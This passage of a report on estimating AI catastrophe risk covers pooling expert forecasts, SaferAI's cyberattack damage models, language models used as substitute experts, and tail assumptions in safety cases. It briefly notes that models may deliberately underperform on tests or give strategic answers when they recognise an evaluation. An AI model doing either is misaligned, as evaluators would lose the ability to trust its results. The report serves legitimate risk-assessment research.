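The mean is right if one of the experts has the correct view and nobody can tell which one. Each view then has a one-in-ten chance of being correct, and the overall chance of a catastrophe is 7.7%. The mean is a natural choice for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because even a small chance that the most worried expert is right could justify a lot of spending. But about two-thirds of the 7.7% comes from that one expert, who may have misread the question or wanted to make a point. Without that expert's answer, the mean is 3%.

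The median is the right summary if extreme answers are mostly mistakes, or if the reader only wants to know what a typical expert thinks. But it can hide the views of a large minority. Four of the ten experts could be certain of a catastrophe and the median would still be 1%. The median is also more sensitive than the mean to changes in low estimates. If the seven experts at 1% changed their answers to 0.001%, the median would fall a thousandfold, but the mean would only fall from 7.7% to 7.0%.

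A third method averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, which gives 2.5% here. It uses every answer without letting the highest dominate, but if even one expert answers zero, the result is zero.

Medians in XPT were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. This is strong evidence for pooling forecasts, but weaker evidence for using medians to estimate catastrophic risk. Many of XPT's questions were about unlikely events, and a method that ignores a few high answers will look accurate on such questions until one of the events occurs.

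Sometimes no average is useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people in two camps, one that gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and another that gave 0.12%. If each camp gets equal weight, the mean is 10%, while averaging the log odds gives 1.7%. Neither camp believes either number, so a reader would learn more from the two original figures and the reasons for them.

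### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

Forecasters who pool probabilities often make the result more extreme, meaning closer to 0% or 100%, because averaging doesn't combine the separate evidence behind each estimate. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 5% of the time. Two experts each find a different, independent reason to think the next one is less likely, and each lowers their estimate to 1%. The average is 1%, but someone who knew both reasons would estimate 0.2%. Ranjan and Gneiting proved more generally that averaging different, well-calibrated probabilities gives a result that isn't extreme enough.

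*Crystal Ball Cup* gives a simple formula for making a probability p more or less extreme:

adjusted probability = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)

If c is above 1, the probability moves towards 0% or 100%, and if c is below 1, it moves towards 50%. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the three averages of the ten experts' estimates.

| Average | Before adjustment | More extreme (c = 1.5) | Less extreme (c = 2/3) |
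|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Log odds | 2.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Mean | 7.7% | 2.4% | 16% |

A general rule to widen experts' estimates would support the last column, since less confident forecasters give probabilities closer to 50%. The usual practice for pooled probabilities supports the column before it. Both can be right, because individual experts may be overconfident while their average, which cancels some of their errors, is underconfident. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting by AI systems, recommends pooling forecasts, recalibrating them against past results and capping the most extreme ones. But forecasters need many known outcomes to recalibrate, and nobody has those for global catastrophes.

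Making the average more extreme is also less justified when experts rely on the same evidence. If the two experts above had both relied on the same paper, they would have had only one reason between them, and the right answer would still be 1%. Experts on AI panels often rely on the same evidence.

The formula also assumes that 50% is the right starting point, so it lowers any probability that is already under 50%. In the example, the experts started from 5%. If they had started from 0.1% and each had found a separate reason to go up to 1%, the right combined answer would be about 9%. Two answers of 1% can therefore combine to 0.2% or 9%, depending on what the experts believed before they saw the evidence. There is no agreed starting point for an AI catastrophe, so the safest course is to report the average unadjusted and show how much an adjustment would change it.

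### Whether better forecasters should count for more

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant link in XPT between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk. In a large panel like that one, giving more weight to people with a good forecasting record would therefore have changed the pooled estimate of risk very little.

In a small panel, weighting could change the estimate a lot by accident. If the expert at 50% in the earlier example had the best record and got double weight, the mean would rise from 7.7% to 11.5%. If that expert had the worst record and got no weight, the mean would fall to 3%. Either change could look like an evidence-based improvement, even if skill on the test questions had nothing to do with judging catastrophes.

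Forecasting skill could still be useful for long-run risks despite this result. Superforecasters and experts scored within 0.18 standard deviations of each other, so there was little difference in accuracy between the groups to reward. With only 38 questions, luck must also have affected the rankings. Accuracy may be a good reason to leave some people out, since a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. In LEAP, the public gave a 35% chance of the smaller harm event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters, so including the public would lower the average.

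More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. A "yes" would favour the experts, but it would be little evidence about whether such a system will cause a catastrophe.

### Belief and plausibility in place of one probability

An expert who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence on both sides or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that experts should show this difference by reporting two numbers, belief and plausibility, instead of one. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

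Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that it will land on a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides certainly have no star. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you judged by only the sides you had seen, you would put the probability at 1/3.

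An expert would divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. To turn this into a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the evidence for by the total evidence. An expert with 25% for and 75% against gets a probability of 25%, and so does one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The first expert's plausibility is 25% and the second's is 99.7%. Lohn shows that two people could have the same belief in a catastrophe but give probabilities of 25% and 0.1%, because they disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

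The method becomes less attractive when an analyst has to combine experts' estimates. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The analyst must decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe, and must choose a rule for handling conflict between the estimates. Dempster's rule spreads the conflicting part over the other categories in proportion, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

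| How the analyst treats the rest | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| All evidence against, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All evidence against, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but each expert only 30% reliable, Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but each expert only 30% reliable, Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |

Combining the same two experts' estimates can produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on the method. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for AI. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a version of the log-odds average. He acknowledges that the existence of several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. Experts could remove some of the ambiguity by stating all three parts directly, but the analyst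 would still have to choose a rule.

Even for one expert, the conversion to a probability is fragile when ignorance is high. In the example with 99.6% ignorance, the 25% depends on the ratio between two tiny numbers. If the expert had assigned 0.1% against catastrophe instead of 0.3%, the probability would be 50%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would also give about 50%. A policymaker weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it might prevent needs a probability, because a belief of 0.1% with a plausibility of 99.7% could justify almost any decision. Lohn thinks high plausibilities might motivate stronger policies, but almost any disaster that nobody can rule out would have a high plausibility.

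Nobody knows whether people can estimate belief and plausibility accurately. Lohn notes that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, though it may be easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true. He hopes there will never be enough catastrophes to test their accuracy, and says the main purpose of these estimates is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. But analysts can at least check ordinary probability estimates against outcomes on other questions, which is how they learned most of what they know about overconfidence.

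Lohn's practical advice is easier to accept than the mathematics. He recommends that policymakers still ask experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. An expert could answer both questions in a few sentences. Two experts might both say 25%, one based on evidence and the other out of ignorance. New research is more likely to change the second expert's mind, but a survey that published only their probabilities would not show this difference.

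## How to judge severity estimates from red teams and misuse models

A red team can show that an AI model can do something harmful, but estimating how much harm would follow takes many more judgements. Suppose testers get a model to write a working exploit in three of 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a 90% interval for the model's success rate on that test runs from about 4% to 34%. More persistent testers might have got a higher success rate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that tests can understate a model's abilities, either because the testers did too little or because the model deliberately underperformed. Every risk estimate that relies on those tests will then be too low.

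To estimate yearly damage from the finding, an analyst needs the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the share of attempts that succeed and the damage per success. If 200 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $500,000 of damage, the total is $20 million a year. The red team's result informs only part of one figure, the success rate, because an attacker with a working exploit still has to get into a victim's network, avoid detection and collect the money.

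Developers tend to stop before this calculation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as "meaningful uplift", and not for how likely or severe the harm would be. System cards, which developers publish with new models, can have the same gap. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, the card for OpenAI's 2024 model o1 gave many measurements of biological capabilities but didn't translate them into real-world risk. Such a card gives no range for damage, so nobody can check it for overprecision.

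### From a test score to yearly damage

Murray and colleagues built their models of AI-aided cyberattacks at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The nine models cover attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. SaferAI's method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method of attack. Their example categories allow 560 combinations, and they modelled nine that seemed realistic and likely to change with AI.
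2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step of the attack and the damage per success. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers without AI, using past incidents, industry data and expert review.
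4. Choose a test score that carries some information about each factor. SaferAI used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit a probability curve to each answer and combine the curves by simulation.

Red-team results could replace the benchmark scores in step four. SaferAI preferred benchmarks because red-teaming is expensive and its results apply only to the model tested, which a newer one soon replaces.

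For step five, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, using the IDEA protocol and the four-step question. In a typical question, they estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had full access to an AI that could reliably solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability, then go through them again after a discussion.

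Step six uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and multiplies the values. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the result is an equally weighted linear pool.

Expected damage was higher with October 2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest increase, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures for "current" AI also went out of date quickly. They were based on a model that solved 55% of Cybench, and the best score had reached 82% by the end of the year.

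### Where the range loses width

Fitting a curve to an expert's estimates can narrow their range. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, which has a fixed minimum and maximum. If the minimum can't be below zero, the maximum can't be more than about 2.2 times the 95th percentile. A fitted curve with a 95th percentile of $100 million therefore gives zero probability to damage above $222 million. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with the same 95th percentile and a median of $10 million would give such damage a probability of about 1.3%.

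SaferAI asked about average damage, and a hard limit is easier to defend for an average than for the worst single attack. But rare, enormous attacks can raise the average a lot. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk if damage has a fat tail, and recommend modelling the tail separately.

Multiplying the factors can remove more width. In the example with $20 million of yearly damage, suppose the 90% interval for each of the four factors runs from a third of its median to three times its median. If every factor has a lognormal distribution, the total depends heavily on whether the errors are related:

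| Correlation between errors (logarithmic scale) | 95th percentile of yearly damage | Mean yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | $180 million | $49 million |
| 0.5 for every pair of factors | $650 million | $190 million |
| Complete | $1.6 billion | $710 million |

Several factors in an estimate may be too low for the same reason. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. Independent errors partly cancel out, because when one factor turns out higher than expected, another often turns out lower, but errors with a shared cause can all push the estimate in the same direction. Most current models still treat the factors as independent. Accounting for the correlations is laborious, since someone would have to estimate one for each pair of factors, and ten factors have 45 pairs.

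SaferAI's method keeps some of the dependence between factors. The experts estimate the chance of success at each step assuming that the attacker completed the one before. Each run also uses a single expert's answers, so if that expert is pessimistic about every factor, the whole run reflects it. But once the AI's benchmark scores are set, the simulation draws that expert's values independently. It also doesn't link the success rate to the number of attackers, although an attack that works more often should attract more people.

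An incomplete list of attacks makes the total too low, however wide the individual ranges are. SaferAI's models give no probability to routes that the researchers left out, and nine scenarios can't cover all of cybercrime. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current models may in effect give lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that a model is safe to release. Murray and colleagues argue that entirely new kinds of attack were likely to be a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months, which reasonably defends a short forecast but not a long one.

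A small error that all the experts share grows when the analyst multiplies the probabilities of each step together. If the experts estimate that attackers succeed at each of ten steps 80% of the time, the analyst will calculate that about 11% of attacks succeed. If the true rate is 85% per step, about 20% succeed, so an error of five percentage points per step cuts the estimate almost in half.

Experts who review someone else's range may also anchor on its width. SaferAI tested one reviewer by falsifying three of 12 probabilities, after warning that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. For one step, SaferAI had replaced its original range of 20% to 90% with 60% to 95%, and the reviewer suggested 40% to 80%. This moved the false range towards the original but widened it only from 35 to 40 percentage points, while the original spanned 70. This is one answer from one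 person, but it is consistent with anchoring.

### Two groups, two kinds of certainty

An earlier SaferAI pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, shows how discussion can make a range look too narrow. The researchers put a cybercrime group's chance of successfully creating malware at 25% without AI. Experts then estimated the chance if the group used AI models that could solve five increasingly hard Cybench tasks. Their estimates were 30% to 35% for the models available at the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

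The experts worked in two separate groups. These are five experts' answers for an AI able to solve a task that had taken the fastest human team about four hours:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A thought such an AI would greatly help criminals with limited technical skill. Group B thought hacking puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware development, where many problems are connected. If SaferAI had run only one group, it would have reported either 33% or 55% to 60%, with little sign that other experts disagreed.

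The disagreement was about what the test meant, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't settle it. The researchers recommend measuring the real task more directly, for example with trials that compare people with and without AI help.

### What narrow ranges do to the expected loss

If a range is too narrow, the average loss is usually too low as well, because rare, large losses contribute so much to an average. Suppose an expert puts the median damage from a successful attack at $10 million and the 95th percentile at $100 million. With a lognormal distribution, the 5th percentile is $1 million, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of damage is:

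σ = ln(100/10) / 1.645 = 1.40

The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), or about $27 million.

Suppose that such 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time. The range from $1 million to $100 million is then a 70% interval, and its ends are 1.036 standard deviations from the median instead of 1.645. That raises σ to 2.22, the 95th percentile to about $386 million and the mean to about $118 million. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of coverage. Its last column caps each loss at $1 billion.

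| True coverage of the "90%" interval | Corrected 95th percentile | Corrected mean | Corrected mean with losses capped at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 million | $27 million | $26 million |
| 80% | $192 million | $50 million | $44 million |
| 70% | $386 million | $118 million | $71 million |
| 50% | $2.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $155 million |

These figures assume that the expert's median is right, that misses fall evenly on both sides, that the lognormal shape holds far into the tail, and that the expert's coverage on past questions applies to this one. The lognormal assumption matters more as the correction grows. At 70% coverage, losses above $100 million account for 88% of the mean, and the cap lowers the mean by about 40%. At 50% coverage, the uncapped mean is higher than the 95th percentile, and the analyst's choice of a largest possible loss affects the answer more than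 any of the expert's estimates.

The assumption about the median matters just as much. Coverage of 70% could also come from ranges that are the right width but centred too low or too high by a factor of about 4.7. The corrected mean is about $126 million if the medians are too low, which is close to the result of widening the ranges, and about $6 million if they are too high. An analyst who knows only the coverage could therefore quadruple an estimate that should have fallen by more than three-quarters. The direction of past misses can show which correction to make.

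Narrow ranges lowered the expected loss in some of SaferAI's results. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage was lower with the AI of October 2025 than without it. Language models supplied the estimates for attackers with AI, partly on the reasoning that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down. The models' ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those for attackers without AI, and Murray and colleagues found that this pulled the averages down further.

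### Language models as substitute experts

SaferAI had the resources to use human experts for only one scenario, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated experts to produce estimates for the other eight. A human expert then checked these estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these quantities are multiplied together, estimates 70% lower for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage would make the total 37 times lower. The human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total risk than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

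Without a true answer, nobody can say which group was closer, but the ranges are easier to judge. The human experts' distributions had heavier tails for more capable AI, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen such systems in use. Claude's distributions had no clear pattern. SaferAI's published prompt includes a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past, but apparently that wasn't enough to make its ranges as wide as the experts'.

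In the benchmark tests by Lorenz and Fritz, the simulated panels' ranges often missed the true success rate, but their best guesses were much better. The best guesses from panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. A language model's accurate best guesses are therefore not a reason to trust its ranges.

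Agreement among simulated experts is also weak evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, first answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models using the same persona. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first answers and by the disagreement between models.

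A model's agreement with human experts can be equally hard to interpret. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware pilot, and GPT-5.1's answers differed from group A's by an average of 5 points. But the two human groups differed by 16.6 points, so a model that matched one group had to differ from the other.

The main advantage of simulated panels is that an analyst can easily rerun them to find out what went wrong. In the ransomware study, the background material listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question instead of widening the original ranges, which would only have hidden the mistake, and GPT-5.1's answers were then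 within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the estimator is the same kind of system as the one it is assessing. Future models that recognise an evaluation might give biased or even strategic answers. Human experts have biases too, but these are less likely to match the biases of the model they are judging.

### Reasons the estimate may be too high

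SaferAI assumes in its models that attackers can use everything an AI is capable of and that defenders don't react. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people can still get around the safeguards on leading AI models, and that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions still push the estimate up. For example, if giving every attacker full access to AI would raise yearly damage from $20 million to $60 million, safeguards that kept four out of five attackers from getting useful help would limit the total to about $28 million.

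Simple multiplication can also exaggerate the effect of more attacks. Twice as many attacks won't necessarily do twice as much damage if attackers compete for the same poorly protected victims, or if companies improve their defences after the first losses. Reported success rates may also be too high, because criminals who discuss their work usually describe attacks that succeeded.

The way experts are asked for estimates may push those estimates upwards. Some participants in the malware pilot said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty made them inclined to raise their estimate each time. Forecasters also greatly overestimated how much language models would help novices in the Active Site trial. Group B's doubts about hacking puzzles are another reason not to assume that a high test score leads to real-world harm.

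A general rule to widen ranges could make these errors worse. The human experts' pooled distribution for ransomware already had a heavy upper tail, with a mean above the 75th percentile, so widening each expert's range before pooling could have overcorrected. Widening also distorts comparisons between risks. If one team widens its estimate for cyberattacks and another leaves its estimate for biological attacks alone, a company could spend its safety budget on the wrong risk.

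The appropriate amount of caution depends on what the estimate is for. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require upper-bound estimates, while a lower bound or a rough direction may be enough to choose between safeguards. Two models can give different estimates of the total damage but the same result for which safeguard would prevent the most.

### Questions to put to a severity estimate

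- What did the testers observe, in how many attempts, and which of the other numbers are judgements?
- Does the figure describe a single attack, an average year or a bad year?
- How often have these experts' ranges contained the truth on similar questions, and did the misses fall on one side or both?
- What is the largest loss that the fitted curve allows, and who chose that limit?
- How much does the 95th percentile rise if the errors in the factors are correlated?
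- Which attackers, targets and methods did the analyst leave out?
- Does the estimate allow for safeguards, and for defenders who respond?
- Did the experts work in one group or several, and how far apart were their first answers?
- If language models supplied any of the numbers, how much do different models disagree?
- Has anyone already widened the ranges, either directly or by pooling experts who disagree?
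- What would show that the estimate is wrong? One of SaferAI's ransomware models, for example, predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each attacker will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cyberattacks to notice.

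## How to set tail assumptions in a safety case

A safety case for an AI model may rest on a claim such as "the chance of catastrophic harm is below one in a million per year". Nobody can observe a risk that small, so the developer has to derive it from larger probabilities that people can judge.

One way to set a tail assumption is to multiply the failure rates of separate barriers. General Electric did this for its reactors in 1966, as Raju (2014) recounts in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. The company expected each of three major subsystems to fail once in a hundred years, so it put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. That figure is right only if the subsystems fail independently. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year,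 independently of the rest, 12 of them would fail in the same year only about once in 100 billion years.

The other way to set a tail assumption is to fit a curve to an expert's percentiles and read the risk from the curve's tail. But a one-in-a-million outcome is 50,000 times less likely than the one-in-20 chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, and the expert may have no opinion about outcomes that rare.

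### Reading a one-in-a-million risk off a curve

Suppose an expert estimates the damage criminals will do with a new model next year, giving a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $100 million, as in the previous section's example. The developer counts losses above $10 billion as catastrophic and assumes losses follow a lognormal distribution.

On a logarithmic scale, $100 million is one factor of ten above the median, a distance the expert has set at 1.645 standard deviations. The catastrophic threshold is three factors of ten above the median, so it is three times as far away, at 4.93 standard deviations. The chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 2.5 million, so the developer can claim "less than one in a million".

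Suppose the expert's 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time, which is still better than many professionals manage. On the same assumptions as before, $100 million is then just 1.036 standard deviations out and the $10 billion threshold is 3.11 standard deviations out, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 1 in 1,100. The expert understates the chance of losses above $100 million by a factor of three (5% instead of 15%), but understates the chance of losses above $10 billion by a factor of more than 2,000.

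The lognormal shape is also an assumption. The log-logistic distribution looks much the same in the middle, but its tail thins out more slowly. Under it, each tenfold increase in the loss divides the odds of exceeding that loss by the same number, in this case 19. The odds of exceeding $100 million are 1 to 19, so the odds are 1 to 361 (19²) for $1 billion and 1 to 6,859 (19³) for $10 billion. The log-logistic has the same 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile as the lognormal, but it makes a catastrophe about 360 times as likely.

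| Curve | True coverage of the "90%" interval | Chance of a loss above $1 billion | Chance of a loss above $10 billion | Loss with a 1-in-1,000 chance of something worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 90% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | $760 million |
| Lognormal | 70% | 1 in 52 | 1 in 1,100 | $9.6 billion |
| Log-logistic | 90% | 1 in 360 | 1 in 6,900 | $2.2 billion |
| Log-logistic | 70% | 1 in 33 | 1 in 180 | $96 billion |

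Asking the expert for more percentiles would hardly help to choose between the curves. The 75th percentile is $26 million on the lognormal curve and $24 million on the log-logistic one, a difference no expert can distinguish. The 99th percentiles are $260 million and $360 million, and even those would take centuries of annual loss data to tell apart. SaferAI's PERT curve gives a $10 billion loss no chance because it stops at about $220 million. The same expert's answers can therefore put the probability of a $10 billion loss at zero (PERT), 1 in 2.5 million (lognormal) or 1 in 6,900 (log-logistic), depending on a choice of curve that the expert probably never saw.

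A better way to set the tail is to ask what could cause a $10 billion loss. It would be wrong to pick the heaviest tail every time, because criminals can't steal more money than exists and a heavy enough tail makes almost any activity look intolerable. Ordinary fraud probably couldn't cause a $10 billion loss, but a worm on the scale of Halstead and Righetti's $100 billion worst cases could. If the expert gives such a worm even a 1-in-10,000 chance next year, that is 250 times the 1-in-2.5-million chance from the curve. The curve describes the kinds of attack the expert had in mind, which may not have included the worm.

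Experts are also more useful on questions about causes. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgements of safety risk plausibly deserve special standing only when they concern well-understood local causes. That may include estimates of how fast a worm spreads through unpatched machines, but not estimates of the 99.9999th percentile of yearly damage.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forgotten worm is one of many mistakes that could make a safety case worthless. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the chance of such a mistake limits how low a risk anyone can credibly claim. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion has really given the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full risk has two parts:

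risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Take a safety case that puts the yearly risk at one in a million. Suppose that the developer is 99% confident in the argument and thinks the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument failed:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the developer's claim of one in a million. The possibility of a flaw accounts for 91% of it, so more work on the original argument can't bring it down much. If the developer had calculated one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

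Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman.

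Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Physicists put the risk that one American collider would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, over a million times the risk they had calculated. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. The researchers' corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion, even lower than the original, so the conclusion that the risk was tiny held despite the flaw.

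*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks gave probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When the calculated probability is that small, the total risk depends almost entirely on how likely the physicist is to be wrong.

When the claimed risk is one in a million, a flaw could mean that the true risk is much higher, but it can't mean that the true risk is much lower, because the claim is already close to zero. If the claimed risk were 30%, it would be reasonable to object that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower.

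### Two more guesses

The harder objection is that the 99% and the one in a thousand are also guesses, and probably worse than those in the safety case. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to get accurate values for either, and they think the risk if the argument fails is the hardest part to estimate. The table shows how much the answer changes when the claim is one in a million.

| Confidence in the argument | Risk if it fails: 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
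|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 530,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 920,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 990,000 |

The results differ by a factor of about 1,000, and reasonable people could defend most of these cells. The formula therefore can't improve a developer's figure, and a regulator who replaced "one in a million" with "1.1 in 100,000" would only swap one unsupported number for another.

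The formula still works as a test of the claim, because the possibility of a flaw adds less than one in a million to the risk only if the two guesses multiply to less than that. A developer who is 99% confident in the argument therefore needs a reason to believe that the risk would stay below 1 in 10,000 even if the argument were wrong. This is easy for a small model that translates menus, because nobody can describe a plausible route from the model to a catastrophe, but the developer of a model that writes working exploits needs a second argument. Without one, the developer hasn't justified the one-in-a-million claim, whichever cell of the table is right.

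### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced the same problem in the 1970s. The public wanted to know how likely a meltdown was, but no commercial reactor of the usual American type had melted down. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large attempt to calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. The study traced accidents forward from a first fault and backward from a meltdown, then combined the probabilities along each path.

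*The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* estimated about one accident with core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation and gave its results an uncertainty of a factor of five. The press release gave a more extreme tail estimate, a one in five billion chance per year that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant.

After heavy criticism, the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. The analysts had ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made the estimate too high, and had dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems, which may have made it too low. But the reviewers were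 certain that the error bands were too narrow. They judged a factor of five too small but couldn't say what the right factor was. One reason was that the analysts had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences.

The choice of distribution can greatly change an estimate, as one of the reviewers' examples shows. The analysts wanted the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail. It was one in a trillion if rods fail independently, and one in a million if a single cause sometimes disables all of them. The analysts assumed a lognormal distribution between these limits and took the middle, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that a normal distribution with the same limits would have given about one in a million. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," they wrote.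 They would have preferred the analysts to publish only the bounds.

The power industry's research institute, EPRI, replied that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. EPRI and the reviewers disagreed about the direction of the error but agreed that the error bars were too narrow. If EPRI was right, the study's estimates were both too high and too narrow, like the space-debris expert's forecasts.

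The NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement that the commission no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission also told its staff to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience" whenever they compared the risk with others.

Two months later, the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. American plants had then run for only about 500 reactor-years. The chance of an accident in that time was 2.5% at the study's estimate of one per 20,000 years, and 12% at the top of its error band, one per 4,000 years. The accident is evidence against the estimate but doesn't refute it. Still, it restored the study's reputation because, according to an NRC history, the analysts had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to a meltdown. They had been much better at finding the ways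 a reactor could fail than at estimating the total risk.

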